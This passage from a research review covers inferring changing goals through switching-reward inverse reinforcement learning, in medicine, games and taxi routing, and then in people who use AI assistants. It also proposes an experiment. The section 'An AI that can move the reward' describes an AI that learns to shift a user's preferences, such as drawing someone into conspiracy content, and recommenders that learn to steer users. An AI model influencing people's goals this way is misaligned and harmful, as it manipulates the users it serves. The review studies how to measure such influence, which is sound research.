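The fitted weights changed in step with policy. INR and creatinine mattered least in 2000 but gained importance after 2002, when doctors began using MELD, a severity score that weights both heavily. They lost importance towards the end of the decade, as more patients received priority for conditions that the score does not reflect, and regained it after a 2015 cap on such exceptions. The model had no information about these events. Bilirubin, also part of MELD, gained importance only in 2008, and Hüyük and colleagues offer only possible reasons for the delay. Each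 feature's importance is a share of a total, so one feature can also appear to lose importance because another gains it.

The dates are good evidence that behaviour changed, but they do not show that learning caused the change. Doctors may have come to believe that INR predicts who will benefit, started to care more about the sickest patients, or simply followed the new rules. One version of the model could in principle separate beliefs from values, because it assumes that decision-makers update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and it also estimates the fixed true weights. But Hüyük and colleagues analysed the real transplants with a second version, which assumes only that $\beta_t$ follows a Gaussian random walk and does not estimate the true weights. Its equations would be the same if $\beta_t$ were a drifting reward like DIRL's. They write that they do not claim to identify anyone's real intentions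 with their method.

They also compared methods on seven simulated decision-makers with known beliefs. For the one who learned everything at once, the mean error was 0.150 with the random-walk version, 0.262 with a single fixed reward, and 0.294 with a method that splits the record into five parts at estimated change points. The splitting method did worse than the fixed reward for all seven decision-makers, probably because it fits each part separately and so has less data for each.

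Researchers have also used change points to study the dam at Lake Como in northern Italy, where an operator decides each day how much water to release. A high lake can flood the city of Como, but a low one leaves too little water for farms downstream in summer. The researchers modelled the operator's priorities as three weights that add up to 1, for avoiding floods, meeting demand and avoiding drought, and searched for the years in which the weights changed. Meeting demand had the largest weight from 1960 to 1988 (0.47), avoiding floods from 1989 to 2002 (0.94), and avoiding drought from 2003 to 2010 (0.59).

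This seems to fit the lake's history well. Its highest recorded flood came in 1987, and extreme droughts followed in 2003, 2005 and 2006. But the match is less independent than it looks, because the fit alone suggested four or five periods, and the researchers chose five as the easiest to interpret in the light of known events. They also warn that extreme weights often indicate badly chosen reward features, and 0.94 is extreme. An operator who had always feared floods, but thought them more likely after 1987, might have behaved in the same way. Over 65 years, moreover, "the operator" was presumably several people, so a new set of weights could reflect a new employee. (The same researchers also grouped drivers in a simulator and Twitter users by their rewards, but each person had one reward throughout.)

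### One aim, several stages

Nguyen and colleagues fitted two rewards to GPS traces from a Singapore taxi company. The traces covered 59 trips, each lasting minutes, with the same origin and destination, and the team mapped them onto 193 road segments. Six of the seven reward features indicate named roads, and the seventh is the remaining distance to the destination. One reward has a penalty of 49 on distance and favours the direct route along Jalan Bukit Merah. The other has a much smaller distance penalty and favours a detour, with its highest weight, 30.5, on Depot Road. Clustering whole trips instead gave two rewards that both described the direct route.

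The probability of switching depends on the taxi's speed. In the fitted model, a driver who wants the direct route almost never changes goal. A driver who wants the detour usually keeps that goal at low speed and drops it at high speed. In one trip that Nguyen and colleagues use as an example, the driver starts with the detour goal on a slow, uphill slip road, then switches to the direct goal when the taxi turns onto a flat road where it can go faster.

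Their explanation shows that speed depends closely on place. All the trips run between the same two points, so a taxi's speed partly reveals how far along the route it is. A model that switches in only one direction could then be describing an early and a late stage of the trip. The goal labels are also doubtful. In the example, the driver goes on to take Depot Road, which the detour reward favours most, but the model assigns that stretch to the direct goal. The study didn't use traffic reports or interviews with drivers, which could have helped settle what the labels mean. A driver who always wants the fastest route and learns about traffic along the way would also seem to change preferences.

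The four phases that PRISM found in the robot-arm recordings may likewise be steps towards one result. They may also largely follow what the camera shows, because Sheng and colleagues formed the 2,048 states by grouping images with similar features from a pretrained vision network. On average, a recording visits 0.37% of these states, or about eight, which is about two per goal. The boundaries between goals were sharp and looked consistent across objects and settings. However, the team named the goals by looking at example recordings and did not score the boundaries against separately labelled events, such as the gripper closing.

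When doctors treat sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, the stages are those of the disease. Yang, Gao and Chi (2023), in *An Offline Time-aware Apprenticeship Learning Framework for Evolving Reward Functions*, started with 52,919 hospital visits by patients with suspected infection. To find examples of good treatment, they trained 100 classifiers to predict septic shock from the data before the first treatment. They kept the 195 visits for which more than 80 classifiers predicted shock but the patient did not develop it. This filter may have selected effective treatment, but it would also select patients for whom the classifiers were wrong.

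The THEMES method divides each visit into segments according to patterns in 14 vital signs and laboratory results, allowing for irregular gaps between measurements. It groups the segments by how doctors decided whether to give antibiotics and fits a policy to each group. It then infers a reward for each combination of disease pattern and policy, and uses these rewards to adjust the segments. The final fit had 11 disease patterns and three policies.

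Yang and colleagues repeated the test on ten random splits of the visits, using 80% for training each time. The AUC in the table is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random step with antibiotics than to a random step without them, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. F1 combines the share of antibiotic decisions that the model predicted with the share of its antibiotic predictions that were correct.

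| Method | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from patient outcomes | 0.552 | 0.286 |
| Recurrent network that copies doctors' actions | 0.537 | 0.312 |
| One policy for all visits | 0.817 | 0.572 |
| One policy per group of whole visits | 0.807 | 0.578 |
| Earlier segmenting method (HIRL) | 0.844 | 0.608 |
| Earlier segmenting method (MIL) | 0.872 | 0.631 |
| THEMES without reward feedback | 0.904 | 0.723 |
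| THEMES | 0.905 | 0.751 |

Reported accuracy was 87% for THEMES and 74% for a single policy, but accuracy is a poor guide here. The published precision and recall imply that doctors gave antibiotics at a little under a quarter of steps, so a model that always predicted "no antibiotics" would be right about 77% of the time.

Dividing visits into segments clearly improved prediction, but inferring rewards contributed much less. Removing the reward feedback lowered the AUC by only 0.001 and F1 by 0.028. The segments come mainly from the patient's condition, and even a doctor whose only aim is to keep the patient alive should treat an early infection differently from severe shock. Some of the gain may also come from extra information, since THEMES uses the previous measurements and the time since they were taken, whereas the single policy uses current values and the past hour's extremes. The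 recurrent network also uses earlier measurements and did badly, but 156 training visits may have been too few for it. Yang and colleagues do not compare the three policies with doctors' stated aims, and their results cover only the prediction of antibiotic decisions.

### Players who react to one another

The largest of these studies, and one of the newest, concerns a game in which the players affect each other. Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pooled earlier laboratory experiments with public-goods games lasting 7 to 30 rounds. In each round, every player receives an endowment $e$ and puts some amount $c_i$ into a common pot. Player $i$ earns

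$$e-c_i+\mu\sum_j c_j,\qquad 0<\mu<1$$

With four players and $\mu=0.4$, someone who contributes 20 gets 8 back and loses 12, while the other three gain 24 between them. After each round, each player sees the others' average contribution.

Players may stop cooperating at different times, which would blur a round-by-round average. So Hausladen and colleagues grouped the players with dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses time so similar sequences match even when their turning points fall in different rounds. They then fitted HIQL, with a player's contribution as the action and the others' average as the state. They chose two intentions, cooperating and defecting, because adding the second brought the largest gain in held-out log-likelihood. But adding it also raised BIC by 75.2, which on the usual definition favours a single intention.

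Some groups kept one intention throughout, as steady cooperators and persistent free-riders would. Another group, the "Switchers" (628 people, 21.4% of the total), had an estimated 39–48% chance of changing intention each round. Hausladen and colleagues interpret the Switchers as actively trying out both strategies, and advise patience with brief defections because these often reverse.

The data support a simpler account almost as well. If the chance of switching were exactly one half, each round's intention would be independent of the last, and the probability of a player's choices would be

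$$\prod_t\Big[\tfrac12\pi_1(a_t\mid s_t)+\tfrac12\pi_2(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

The expression in brackets is a single policy, and HIQL's rewards are flexible enough to produce any such policy from one goal. A player with one goal who varied contributions at random would therefore fit the data exactly as well as one who switched. At a switching rate of 45% in both directions, the correlation between intentions in successive rounds is only 0.1, so little distinguishes the two accounts. Of the 628 Switchers, 456 played seven-round games and so made only seven choices each. The share of Switchers fell from 41% in those games to 10% in 20-round games and zero in 30-round games. Hausladen and colleagues suggest that players settle on a strategy as they gain experience, but having more choices per person may also make it harder to mistake chance variation for switching.

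Two other groups changed in ways that a fixed strategy could explain. Players in one group contributed a lot at first, then abruptly began free-riding, each at a different round. Hausladen and colleagues liken this to a "grim trigger", a plan to cooperate until someone else defects and then never again. Players in the other group contributed less and less, and defected fully towards the end. Purely selfish players might do the same, contributing early to keep the others generous and then taking advantage of them. The state in the HIQL fit does not include the round number or what happened in earlier rounds, so the model can represent either plan only as a change of intention.

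The game also comes closest to an environment that responds to a person's goal, because the other players can guess that person's motives and adjust their own contributions. HIQL assumes a fixed environment, in which a given contribution always has the same chance of each response. Yet average contributions in such games typically fall over time, so the others tend to give less in response to a generous player in later rounds. If that player then gives less too, HIQL may infer a new intention when only the others' behaviour has changed.

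In the other five records, the surroundings mostly respond to people's actions, not their goals. A patient's condition depends on the antibiotic, whatever the doctor's reason for giving it. Liver policy differs in part, since the 2015 cap was presumably a reaction to how doctors had used exceptions, but that response took years. None of the six studies includes a partner that infers the person's goal and adapts its behaviour to it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) discusses an earlier model in which a robot helps someone who is still learning which options are most rewarding. The results for that model cover how well the robot can help, but not how to recover the person's reward.

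## Recovering goal shifts in people who use an AI system

An AI assistant's replies can change a person's goal as well as respond to it. Someone who asks for help with a report may, three replies later, want to rewrite the whole document or just chat. Nobody appears to have fitted a switching-reward model to people in this situation. The mathematics needs only a small extension, but the causal effect of a reply is hard to estimate. Replies depend on the user's state, so in ordinary chat logs a reply that has no effect can appear to change people's goals.

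### Giving the AI's reply a place in the model

At turn $t$, a user with goal $z_t$ in situation $s_t$ sends a message $a_t$. The AI replies with $o_t$, and the user may adopt a new goal before writing the next message. The goal transition model therefore has to take the AI's reply as an input, along with the current goal and the situation:

$$\Lambda_{ij}(s_t,o_t)=P(z_{t+1}=j\mid z_t=i,\,s_t,\,o_t)$$

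Two existing models already have room for $o_t$, because they let switching depend on the state. Ke and colleagues would only need to count the latest reply as part of the state. Nguyen and colleagues come even closer. In their model, switching can depend on something the agent sees only on arrival, like the taxi's speed, and nobody can read an AI's reply before it arrives either. If $\varphi(s,o)$ lists the features of the situation and the reply, their formula becomes

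$$\Lambda_{ij}(s,o)=\frac{e^{\omega_{ij}\cdot\varphi(s,o)}}{\sum_m e^{\omega_{im}\cdot\varphi(s,o)}}$$

where $\omega_{ij}$ are the weights for moving from goal $i$ to goal $j$, and one reference goal has weights of zero. A feature might be 1 when the reply contains a joke and 0 otherwise. With three goals and five features, the model has 30 weights. A separate set of probabilities for each of 400 combinations of situation and reply would take 2,400 numbers.

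EM works as before. The forward-backward algorithm uses the value of $\Lambda_{ij}$ for each step's situation and reply instead of a constant, and the update for the switching weights maximises

$$\sum_t\sum_{i,j}w_t(i,j)\,\log\Lambda_{ij}(s_t,o_t)$$

where $w_t(i,j)$ is, as in SWIRL, the probability of goal $i$ at turn $t$ and goal $j$ at the next. This is a weighted logistic regression, and EM still updates the rewards separately.

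The probabilities of the AI's replies cancel out of the calculation. The AI receives the conversation but not the user's goal, so the probability of its reply, given the conversation so far, is the same whichever goal the user has. This would fail if the AI used information missing from the log, such as a stored memory of the user or the user's tone of voice, because its replies would then contain clues about the goal that the calculation leaves out.

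The state in which the user writes the next message must also include the AI system's reply, because a reply can change what users write without changing their goals. Suppose that users who want to work send an off-topic message 10% of the time, and users who want to chat do so 80% of the time. After the system makes a joke, 24% of the messages from users who had been working are off-topic. Perhaps the joke gave a fifth of them the chat goal, since $0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.8=0.24$, or perhaps no goals changed and some users were just being polite. The message after that distinguishes the two explanations. If no goals changed, the off-topic share falls back to 10%. If a fifth of the users now want to chat, and 90% of them keep that goal for another turn while nobody else switches, the share is still about 23%. A model in which jokes can affect goals but not wording would treat both cases as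 a change of goal.

PRISM could use the text of the reply directly, because Sheng and colleagues allow its recurrent network to take any observation as input, including the output of a pretrained encoder. But PRISM does not link successive goals, so it would estimate how likely each goal is after a joke, not how likely a joke is to move someone from one particular goal to another.

### An AI that can move the reward

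Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe the same process from the AI's side. In their model the AI is the agent, $a$ is its action, and $\theta$ is the person's current reward function. A single transition function covers both the world and the person:

$$\mathcal T(s',\theta'\mid s,\theta,a)$$

If the next situation and the next reward are independent given the present, this splits into the probability of the next situation and a goal transition model, in which $\theta$ is the goal and $a$ is the AI's reply. Carroll and colleagues assume that these probabilities are known and ask what the AI should aim for. They note that in practice someone would have to learn them, and a switching IRL model is one way to try. However, their $\theta$ includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, so an estimated change in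 $\theta$ would not show which of these had changed.

Their main example shows why such estimates would be useful. Bob would rather not see conspiracy theories, but seeing one makes him want more. The first has a reward of −100 under his original reward function, and each later one has a reward of +100 under his new one. An AI that maximises Bob's total reward, scoring each moment by the reward function he has then, will therefore change his preferences if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either encourages unwanted influence or can make the AI so cautious that it does nothing.

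They define an AI as influencing someone's rewards if those rewards evolve differently than they would with an AI that takes no action. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly measures the distance between a person's expected preferences under a proposed AI and under a baseline, and limits the change per step and in total. A goal transition model could predict the person's goals in both cases. Suppose that 10% of users abandon their original goal each turn under the baseline and 12% under the proposed AI, and that none return to it. After ten turns, 35% still have their original goal under the baseline and 28% under the proposed AI. The result depends on the choice of baseline. A silent assistant is a poor one because its users would leave, so an assistant that gives a plain answer to each question is probably a better baseline.

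Recommender systems offer a simpler version of the problem. Each choice from a list can be treated as a one-step decision, so there are no long-run values to infer, as in the model of liver allocation. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) learned how preferences respond to recommendations without using IRL. They assumed that users choose by a known rule. If $u$ is the user's current preference and $x$ describes an item, the probability of choosing that item is proportional to its share of the list times $e^{\beta x\cdot u}$, where $\beta$ sets how consistent the choices are. They trained a neural network to take a user's past lists and choices and output probabilities for the next preference. They then used the choice rule to turn these probabilities into a prediction of the next choice, which they compared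 with the recorded one.

The test used 10,000 simulated histories of ten choices each. The network predicted preferences almost as well as a method that knew the true dynamics, and it also predicted how preferences would change under a random recommender, the baseline. Its errors were larger for a recommender that had learned to steer users. On a combined score for engagement and for staying close to two reference paths, the network predicted 7.17 for that recommender, but the true score was 3.36. For a recommender with a penalty for shifting preferences, the predicted score was 15.15 and the true score was 15.52. The network ranked the two recommenders correctly but greatly overestimated the one that steered users, presumably because that recommender led users into situations that were rare in the training data.

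Carroll and colleagues considered using an EM method for hidden Markov models to learn the choice formula and the preference dynamics jointly. They rejected it partly because it needs a known number of hidden dimensions and cannot represent nonlinear dynamics. The second objection is weaker for a small set of goals, because a table of switching probabilities can describe any memoryless pattern of movement between them. They also argue that inferring preferences is almost impossible without assuming some choice model. Switching IRL also assumes a choice model, in which people follow a Boltzmann policy.

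### Jokes that follow boredom

Suppose a user is bored on half of all turns. The user switches goals with probability 0.18 when bored and 0.02 otherwise. The AI has learned to detect boredom, and it jokes on 80% of bored turns and 20% of other turns. The jokes have no effect on the user's goals.

Half of all replies contain a joke, and 80% of those come on bored turns. The switching rate after a joke is therefore

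$$0.8\times0.18+0.2\times0.02=0.148$$

and after any other reply it is

$$0.2\times0.18+0.8\times0.02=0.052$$

A switch follows 14.8% of jokes but only 5.2% of other replies. In the logistic formula, the joke feature would get a weight of about 1.15, implying that a joke roughly triples the odds of a switch, although its true weight is zero. A larger log would make the estimate more precise but no more accurate, and held-out log-likelihood would not reveal the error, because jokes do predict switching in this log.

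If the log recorded boredom, the analyst could include it in the situation and the gap would disappear. An imperfect measure of boredom helps much less. With a text classifier that labels boredom correctly 80% of the time, the switching rates on turns labelled "bored" are 17.1% after a joke and 10% otherwise. On the remaining turns, they are 10% and 2.9%. The gap is 7.1 percentage points in both groups, down from 9.6 without the classifier.

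Random assignment solves the problem. If a coin toss decides whether each reply contains a joke, half the replies with jokes and half the replies without them come on bored turns. Both groups then have a switching rate of $0.5\times0.18+0.5\times0.02=0.10$, so the gap disappears. The analyst doesn't need to measure boredom or even think of it.

An AI that reads only text can react only to what the text contains, so its developer can also estimate the probability that it jokes at a given point by running it many times on the same conversation up to that point. The developer then weights each joke by one over that probability, and each reply without a joke by one over the probability of not joking, which gives 10% for both groups in the example. This method works only if the AI's replies vary. If the AI always jokes in a certain kind of conversation, the log contains no replies without a joke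 for comparison. The developer also needs the exact version of the AI that produced the log and everything it received, including stored memories.

Neither approach isolates the effect of humour. A reply with a joke may also be longer or friendlier, and the estimate includes the effects of those differences. The joke may also affect what the AI does later. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which analyses a field experiment with celebrity content, distinguishes a platform's learned model of a user from the user's actual preference. Changing someone's recommendations can update that model, so later recommendations change even if the person's taste does not. Similarly, an assistant with a memory could joke more often with anyone who once laughed.

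People's past choices cause a similar difficulty. *A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past* (2026) estimates how the probability of picking one of two options rises with the share of earlier picks that went to it. The probability could rise because choosing an option makes people like it more. But it would also rise if people had fixed tastes that differed from person to person, since those who prefer an option would choose it more often both earlier and later.

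Researchers have already run experiments of the kind needed here, though without IRL. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, randomly assigned 200 US adults to discuss a stranger's dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, or to read a fixed AI-generated text. The chatbots had instructions not to recommend anything or promote any values. On a standard questionnaire afterwards, people who had chatted gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones than the readers did. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points, a small to medium effect. It had almost vanished by the next task, which involved no AI, so a study that questioned people a day later would probably have missed it. Participants' opinions of the chatbot did not predict whose values shifted, so asking users whether they found an AI helpful or trustworthy cannot replace measuring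 their goals.

Longer studies need control groups as well. *Tailored to you* (2026) found that users felt closer to an AI and disclosed more to it as the sessions went on. Several such effects were similar across the experimental groups, so a change over time may not come from the treatment. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a month-long experiment with OpenAI that randomly assigned people to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. This design can show whether preferences change overall, but linking a change of goal to a particular reply would require randomising individual replies.

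Experiments can also check a model fitted to ordinary logs. For *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), Netflix randomly assigned users to eight groups of about a million and showed each group more of one category for five weeks, to test whether a model based on everyday variation in recommendations gave the right causal effects. A goal transition model for an AI assistant would need the same kind of check.

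### From conversations to states and actions

Even with random replies, IRL needs a set of states, and language doesn't come with one. An analyst can create one by sorting messages into categories. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) does this for conversations with AI companions, sorting each user message into one of five states of vulnerability before applying IRL. But it treats the chatbot as the agent, so it infers a reward function for the chatbot and doesn't estimate the user's goals. The choice of categories also limits what IRL can infer. If the categories don't record whether a joke was funny, IRL can't infer that the user values only funny jokes.

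Language models can instead turn each message into a long list of numbers that preserves much more of its meaning. Tables of rewards would then no longer work, but Rawat and Rust describe methods that can handle very large state spaces without known transition probabilities. These methods combine neural networks with estimates learned directly from recorded steps. The Google Maps route model has 360 million parameters, and SWIRL can use a model-free solver too. These solvers make the calculation feasible, but rewards remain as ambiguous in conversations as in mazes because of the potential shifts described earlier.

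The AI is an unusually easy part of the user's environment to study, because its developer can send it the same message a thousand times and measure how often it gives each kind of reply. The environment also includes events outside the conversation that the log doesn't record. For example, a user's next message may depend on whether the code ran or what a colleague thought of the draft.

Conversations are also short. Someone who sends eight messages has seven chances to change goal, so at a rate of 10% they would switch 0.7 times on average, which is far too few to estimate one person's switching probabilities. Pooling conversations across users helps, because about 15,000 such conversations contain as many messages as there are moves in the labyrinth data used for SWIRL, and large AI services have far more. But pooling gives an average effect, which could be zero if jokes make half of all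 users more likely to change goal and the other half less likely.

Users also leave conversations, typically without giving the assistant any explicit feedback (*Flipping the Dialogue*, 2025). If jokes drive bored users away, those who stay will seem more committed to their goals, even when the AI assigned jokes at random. The model should therefore include leaving as a possible outcome of each turn instead of covering only the conversations that continue.

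Users also change their requests as they learn what the AI can do. Someone who asks for a chart, gets a bad one and then asks for a table may still want the same thing. Someone who discovers that the AI can check prices may start asking about them without caring more about money. These are changes in belief, one of the four explanations for a mouse's turn, and they are likely to be common among new users. A model that tracks only goals will misclassify many of them as goal switches.

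### Goals that people state outright

Unlike mice, people often say what they want, and a language model can read these stated goals directly, without IRL. Much recent work takes this approach. *OnGoal* (2025) uses a language model to extract the questions, requests, offers and suggestions in each user message and merge similar ones into a list of goals, which the user can edit. *Proactive Guidance of Multi-Turn Conversation in Industrial Search* (2025) describes a search system that compares each new query with the earlier dialogue to detect a shift in the user's goal. Both systems track what users ask for, but neither is designed to measure whether the AI's answers changed it.

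Goal shifts are hard to infer from requests, because a new request doesn't always mean a new goal. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) distinguishes three cases. A user looking for a restaurant in New York may reveal a detail ("I am vegan"), revise one (Brooklyn instead of New York) or switch to another task (booking a table). In the first case, only the AI's knowledge of the goal changes. In the third, the goal may not have changed either, since booking a table may be the next step towards dinner. Tack and colleagues turned existing test problems into conversations containing two changes of each kind. GPT 5.5 solved 99% of the maths problems when it received them in one message, but 80.5% in these conversations. The changes followed a fixed schedule, so the AI's replies had no influence on when the user's intent changed.

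A change that the user considers and rejects can cause errors too. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tested eight models on 414 tasks. Average accuracy was 92% when the whole task came in one message and 55% when the user revealed it over several turns. It fell to 47% when the user also proposed a change and then rejected it, and the extra errors often contained the rejected content. The tests measured task performance rather than goal labelling, and additional training raised accuracy by about 11 points. Still, this type of error would be especially harmful in a study of influence. If an AI suggests a new plan, every user declines, and the labelling model mistakes 8% of those refusals for new goals, suggestions would seem to raise the switching rate by up to 8 points, even with random assignment.

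Other systems try to infer preferences that users don't state. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) tests a tutoring assistant on students whose preferred teaching style changes between the second and seventh turn. The assistant can respond one turn after the student's reply first reflects the change. Its lessons fitted the students' preferences better than those of an unadapted model in 56% of comparisons, and it won 43% of comparisons against a version given advance notice of the change. These results are encouraging for quick adaptation, but the experimenters chose when each preference changed, so the test doesn't cover changes that the assistant itself causes.

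*Know You Before You Speak* (2026) comes closest to the required transition model. It prompts a language model to update its beliefs about a user's readiness to change, using the probability of the next state given the current state and the assistant's last action. This probability has the right form, but the paper asks a language model to reason with it rather than estimating it from the behaviour of many users.

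Whether IRL adds anything to an accurate goal classifier depends on what researchers want to learn. Rawat and Rust discuss the equivalent choice in economics, where a purely statistical model can predict the effect of a new policy if past policies varied enough, but predicting the effect of something without precedent requires a model of what people want. Similarly, a goal classifier is enough to find out whether jokes make users change goals, provided the jokes are randomly assigned. A reward function is useful for predicting what users would do in a situation that no one has recorded, such as with an AI that can book things for them. Rewards might also reveal goals that people don't mention or don't notice.

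### Simulated users as a test bed

Before studying real users, researchers can test a method on simulated ones whose goals they know. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, built a simulator in which the AI's reply changes what the user wants. Each simulated user has a tree of intents that runs from vague to specific, such as "an animal", "a pet" and "a cat". At first the user knows only the vague ones. If $I_t$ is the set of intents known at turn $t$, and $\mathcal R(I_t)$ the set of refinements just below them in the tree, then

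$$I_{t+1}=I_t\cup\{I'\in\mathcal R(I_t):\ \text{the AI's reply asks about or satisfies } I'\}$$

A poem about a dog may lead the simulated user to realise that the animal should be a pet. Enough replies that come close without matching can also reveal an intent. The user's goals therefore follow a transition model that takes the AI's reply as an input, and the researchers know the model's true form. A method that cannot recover this model from simulated conversations is unlikely to succeed with real ones.

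The simulator represents only one kind of change, in which users never abandon an intent and the AI can reveal only what they were already disposed to want. Kim and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They also used the simulator to train assistants. When 75 people wrote texts with anonymised models, they were more satisfied and finished sooner with the model trained with the simulator. This result supports using the simulator for training, but it doesn't show that real users' goals change as the equation describes.

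Simulators trained on real conversations may sound more like people, but *Flipping the Dialogue* gives each simulated user one high-level intent for the whole conversation. These users can follow up on an answer, but the experimenter would have to add any change of goal. *SimUSER* (2025) produces changing preferences. Its 50 simulated film viewers saw only action and horror films and came to rate those genres higher, especially after 20 pages of recommendations. Real people also tend to like things more after repeated exposure, but a language model may have read about that effect, so its imitation is weak evidence of how strongly a real recommender changes tastes. The paper calls for validation on other data. Researchers can use simulated users to test whether a fitting method works, but not to estimate how much an AI influences people.

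### A study that could test the method

A first study should use a task with few states and a known change of goal. For example, adult volunteers could plan a weekend trip with an AI planner, sending twelve messages each. The planner records whether the user has settled the destination, transport, hotel and budget, and whether its last reply contained a suggestion, which gives 32 states. The researchers sort messages into about ten types, such as asking for options, comparing prices and confirming a choice. Participants receive a bonus based at first on the comfort of the trip.

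A coin toss decides how each reply ends. Half end with a suggestion to consider another destination, and half with a neutral sentence of the same length. At a random turn, each participant also receives one of three notices:

| Notice | What changes | What a correct model should find |
|---|---|---|
| The bonus now depends on a low price | goal | a switch at that turn |
| The AI can now check live prices | belief about the AI | no extra switches |
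| A neutral notice of the same length | nothing | the usual rate of switching |

Both of the first two notices should lead to more questions about prices, so a method that only counts topics would confuse them.

On a quarter of turns, the planner asks participants to tick their main aim. The researchers don't fit the model to these answers, so they can use them to check the goals it infers. Asking about goals may change them, so a quarter of the participants never see the question, and comparing the two groups' messages would show whether the question has an effect. *PRISM-X* (2026), which is unrelated to the IRL model PRISM, used a different check that suits longer periods. It showed 530 returning participants their earlier description of ideal AI behaviour, asked whether it still represented their preferences, and let them edit it.

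The number of participants needed depends on how accurately the model infers goals. Suppose suggestions raise the switching rate from 10% to 12%. If the model always identified the goal correctly, about 3,800 turns with a suggestion and 3,800 without would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it chose between two goals and were right on 90% of turns, with independent errors, many apparent switches would be mistakes. The observed rates would then be 24.4% and 25.7%, and the study would need about 18,000 turns of each kind, or about 3,300 people with eleven chances to switch each. These people would also give roughly 6,800 direct answers about their aims, enough to detect a difference of about three percentage points in how often people name a particular goal after a suggestion.

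The researchers would first run the analysis on simulated participants, then fit the model to some of the real ones and test it on others. They should compare it with a goal classifier that doesn't infer rewards and with a fixed-reward model whose state records the bonus rule. The second comparison would test whether the "switches" are just responses to the notice. Another group, excluded from the fit, would use a planner in which changing the destination cancels the hotel. The other data contain no examples of this rule, but a model can calculate what people should do from what they want and how the new planner works.

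The study would succeed if the model met three conditions, which the researchers should fix in advance:

- It places a switch within one turn of the notice for at least 80% of the people whose bonus changed. At a background rate of 10%, chance alone would do so for about 27%. It also finds no more switches after the live-price notice than after the neutral one.
- Its estimate of how much suggestions change people's goals agrees, within the margin of error, with the difference in the aims that people ticked after the two kinds of reply.
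- It predicts the messages of the group with the new cancellation rule better than the goal classifier does.

The first two results would show that the model can detect goal changes and measure how much the AI contributed to them. But without the third, the inferred rewards would have added nothing to the simpler classifier, so the researchers could use that classifier instead.
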